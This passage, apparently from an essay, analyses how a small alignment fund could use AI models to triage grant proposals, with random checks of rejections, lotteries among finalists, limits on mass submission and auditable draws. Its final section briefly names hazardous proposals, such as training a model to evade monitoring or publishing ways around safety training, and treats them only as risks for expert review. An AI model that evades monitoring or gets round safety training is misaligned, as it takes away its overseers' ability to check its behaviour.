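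Small funders therefore have to pool rounds. A fund with one round a year would need a decade to gather enough evidence, and would probably replace its AI model several times before then. Ten funders that use the same model could gather that evidence in a year if they agree on what their readers are looking for. They should also keep every deserving proposal they find, so that they can test whether each new model would have passed it.

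A small check is more useful for catching a terrible filter. The language model in the Indian study rejected 715 proposals, about a quarter of which the committee had wanted. More than 80 percent of the time, six proposals picked at random from those 715 would include at least one the committee had wanted.

The check measures what lawyers who search large document collections call *elusion*, the share of unread documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The sample is that large because it has to work for any level of elusion. In the hypothetical fund, where elusion is about 5 percent, roughly 440 readings would be enough, but at six per round they would still take more than 70 rounds.

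#### A check that led to action

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on heat from cities, used a similar check. After a language model rejected 2,343 papers in a second screening, the researchers sampled 90 high-confidence rejections and 60 medium-confidence ones. None of the 90 was relevant, so the miss rate among high-confidence rejections was probably below about 4 percent, and the researchers accepted those rejections.

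They also found no relevant papers among the 60. But nine had looked promising enough to need a full reading, so the researchers went back through all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 relevant papers. The sample was useful even though it contained no relevant papers, because the researchers treated near misses as a reason to look further. Similarly, the alignment fund could read more proposals on a topic whenever one of its six random picks comes close to winning.

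The fund could also sample the rejections more evenly by dividing the 146 into six blocks by rank and drawing one proposal from each. It would then always check some proposals just below the cut and near the bottom. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) notes that accepting every *n*-th case, without randomization, can also provide the missing evidence. But applicants or staff who know the pattern could exploit it, so a random draw is safer.

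### What it means to deserve funding

In the climate review, researchers could check the language model because they had clear criteria for a relevant paper. They conclude that people should delegate a task to AI only if they understand it well enough to judge the result. Safety research often doesn't meet that condition, because nobody can observe how much a project would reduce the risk from future AI systems.

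In practice, "seven of the 146 deserve funding" means only that the fund's readers would have chosen those seven if they had read them. The check measures how often the model and the readers disagree, and the fund should describe the result that way. Safety researchers often disagreed about proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues, so a different group of readers might pick a different seven.

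Readers' mistakes also distort the result. A reader who approves 80 percent of deserving proposals and 5 percent of the others would, after reading all 146, approve about 5.6 deserving proposals and 7 undeserving ones. More than half of the apparent false rejections would then be the reader's own mistakes. If the fund counted only proposals that a second reader independently approved, about 4.5 deserving ones and 0.3 others would remain, provided the two readers make different mistakes.

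The two unusual winners that "la Caixa" reviewers had turned down suggest that readers who share a taste may reject the same unusual proposals. The alignment fund could invite a reader who rejects the field's usual assumptions, and give that reader the six random proposals mixed with some from the top 54. Proposals that only this reader likes are not necessarily good, but they would show the fund where its usual readers' taste most affects their judgments.

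Even perfect readers wouldn't entirely remove the selective labels problem, because reading a rejected proposal shows what people think of it but not what the research would have found. To learn that, the fund would have to give money to some projects its readers had turned down. With 20 grants a year and no good measure of success, it would probably learn too little to justify using places this way.

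### A draw among close finalists

The fund could also randomize after the readers have finished. Suppose they agree to fund 14 of the 60 proposals and reject 34, which leaves 12 proposals for six places. The fund could draw lots among the 12, with either equal odds or odds that rise with the score, as in a Clipped Linear Lottery.

The main benefit of the draw is a shorter meeting. If the readers really can't tell the 12 apart, it also loses nothing. The fund could test this by asking two readers to rank the 12 separately. If their rankings clearly agree, the fund should use them instead.

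Like the Swiss draw, this one happens after triage and can't help proposals rejected there, so the fund would be wrong to advertise it as protection against the model's mistakes.

### Random assignment of models and rubrics

Finally, the fund could randomly assign half of the proposals to one AI model and half to another. Each model would rank its own 100 and send its top 30 to the readers. A common pass mark would be unfair because some models grade more harshly than others.

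This comparison also needs several rounds. Even if the two models were equally good, in about one round in ten one would look better by chance, with readers funding at least 14 proposals from its half and at most six from the other's.

There is a simpler way for AI models because, as D'Amour points out, anyone can run them on past cases to see what they would have decided, which is impossible with people. The fund could therefore have both models rank all 200 proposals and send readers a sample of those the models disagree on. It could also combine the two rankings into one.

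Random assignment makes more sense for rubrics that people follow, because a reviewer who has judged a proposal by one rubric can't read it afresh with another. The fund could ask reviewers to judge a random half of the proposals mainly on importance and the other half mainly on the soundness of their methods, and see how the choices differ.

Such a trial can also help evaluate an AI model that the fund has not yet used. D'Amour explains Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that a randomized trial of two human decision policies narrows the range of possible answers about an untried AI system more than comparing the system with each policy alone. For example, loan officers who follow a lenient policy approve some people whom stricter officers would refuse, so the lender sees the outcomes of more kinds of loan. The fund still would not learn the outcomes of proposals that fail under both rubrics.

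Varying the models can also discourage gaming, because applicants can't tailor a proposal to a model if they don't know which one will score it. Goldberg and colleagues add that randomizing reviewer assignments helps conference organisers measure the effects of their own policies.

### The same money without chance

Shortlisting at Stanford Impact Labs cost roughly $43 per proposal with people and $3 with AI. At those prices, having two more models rank all 200 proposals would cost about $1,140, the price of about 27 human readings. The table compares the options under the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

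| Arrangement | Proposals people read | Deserving ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strict cut | 60 | 13.7 |
| One model, random check | 60 | 13.3 |
| Average of three models, strict cut | 60 | 15.0 to 16.1 |
| One model, more human readings | 87 | 16.3 |

More models and more human readings both help considerably, and at these prices they help about equally. The lower figure for three models assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, and the higher figure assumes 0.2. Having models score each proposal would cost much less than Stanford's system, which compares proposals in a long tournament, so the fund could afford both more models and more readings.

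Yusuf's results also suggest the fund shouldn't expect too much from adding a single human reader. Two human reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24, and the best model's correlation with one reviewer was 0.19. Panel members agreed more with each other (0.38) than with the model (0.14), although some of that agreement could come from what they had all read or heard.

The results also depend on how the fund combines the models. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, all three models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. A funder that wants few false rejections should reject only what every model rejects. In the Indian study, keeping every proposal selected by either the language model or the keyword method would have passed 464 of the 959 proposals and missed at most 68 of the 323 that the committee selected.

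The fund should also ask whether it has to stop at 60. At the pace of the TASTE researchers, two people could read and discuss the other 146 in about 49 combined hours, if these proposals were as short as the ones those researchers read. The fund could also ask applicants for a one-page summary first and have people read them all. It would then need neither the strict cut nor the check on it.

#### Reserved places

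Another option is to reserve places for particular research directions. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare a project on AI news systems in a language with few speakers with one on a widely used English-language system. The second looks more feasible because the data already exist. They argue that if funders always choose on that basis, the less widely spoken language stays poorly studied because nobody studied it before. In alignment, a familiar topic such as jailbreaks may have a similar advantage over a question that nobody yet knows how to measure.

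Reserved readings reach a neglected direction more reliably than a random check does. Suppose eight proposals address such a direction and all of them fall outside the model's top 54. A random check of six has a 29 percent chance of including any of the eight. If the fund instead reserves those six readings for the best-ranked proposal in each of six neglected directions, including this one, it will certainly read one of the eight.

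Reserving grants is riskier, because the best proposal in a direction may still be poor. The fund could require that proposal to meet the usual quality bar and return the place to the general competition if it doesn't. As with the directed team of AI agents, an idea that fits none of the listed directions gets no help. The fund could split the six readings, with four for listed directions and two drawn at random from everything else. With two random readings per round instead of six, the fund would take three times as long to learn how often the model errs, so this suits a fund that cares more about breadth than about measuring its model.

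### Mass submission

Randomization would add to the incentive to submit many proposals, which AI has already made easier to write. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 separate applications in a single round. NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds digital infrastructure, describes "an avalanche of additional proposals" of much lower quality after it allowed moderate use of AI.

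In the hypothetical fund, a low-ranked proposal has a 4 percent chance of entering the random check. If its author submits 40 variants and none reaches the top 54, the chance that a reader sees at least one rises to 77 percent, while the chance for each of the other low-ranked proposals falls to about 3 percent. The damage is limited because the check only gets a proposal read, not funded. If grants were instead drawn with equal odds from all proposals above a low quality bar, submitting variants would directly raise the author's chance of funding.

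NLnet responded by banning generative AI for writing proposals, except to support accessibility needs. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, but it also limits each investigator to six applications per year. The limit is the better remedy here because it doesn't depend on detecting AI text. If each person could submit only two proposals, the author's chance of having one read would be at most about 8 percent. The fund should count a proposal toward the limit of everyone named as a lead applicant, as NIH does, so that team members can't avoid the limit by taking turns as lead. It should also group near-identical proposals from different people and give each group a single entry. A model can suggest the groups, but a person should confirm them, since two teams may have had the same idea independently.

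### Repeated draws

If the people who run a draw dislike the result, they may be tempted to run it again. A proposal they favour that has a 50 percent chance of winning one draw has an 88 percent chance of winning at least one of three.

Random checks have the same weakness. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in legal document searches, in which a team samples the unread documents, resumes the search if the sample contains a relevant one, and repeats this until a sample contains none. The paper cites a detailed analysis of how this rule fails. In the hypothetical fund, a model that misses seven deserving proposals has a 74 percent chance of passing such a test on the first attempt, 93 percent within two attempts, and 98 percent within three. The fund should therefore count every sample it has drawn, including those that contained a deserving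 proposal the model had missed.

For draws, outsiders need a way to confirm that there was only one. The climate review used a fixed random seed, a starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. This lets others reproduce the sample, but a seed that the organiser picks can't prove that the organiser didn't try several. An auditable draw would close that gap:

1. Give each eligible proposal a code, and publish the codes and their odds before the draw.
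2. Name a future source of random numbers that the fund can't control, such as a national lottery on a certain date.
3. Publish the program that will turn those numbers into a selection.
4. Publish the selected codes, and explain any cancelled draw.

Applicants can then rerun the program, and the codes keep unsuccessful proposals confidential. For the random check, the fund should publish the codes only after the readers have finished, or the readers will know which six proposals the model rejected. If the fund deposits a copy of the list with an outside body before the draw, it can still prove that it didn't change the list.

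### Weak and hazardous projects

Most of the 146 rejected proposals are weak, and a draw that awarded money directly to some of them would waste most of it. The random check avoids this because it only selects proposals for people to read, and a proposal must then beat the others to win a place. For the draw among finalists, the fund should admit only proposals that at least two readers would be content to fund. If fewer proposals than places meet that standard, it should leave the remaining places empty.

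Alignment research that could do harm needs a separate rule. One project might train a model to evade monitoring, and another might publish new ways around safety training. Quality scores won't catch these risks, because a technically excellent proposal can still be too dangerous to fund. People with relevant expertise should review the risks of every finalist before any draw and be able to exclude a project or require safeguards. The draw shouldn't override their decisions.

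An AI filter for hazards can also wrongly reject proposals, because research on defending against an attack often has to describe the attack. The fund could check a few of the filter's rejections at random too, but it should send them to security specialists rather than mix them with the proposals its ordinary readers see.
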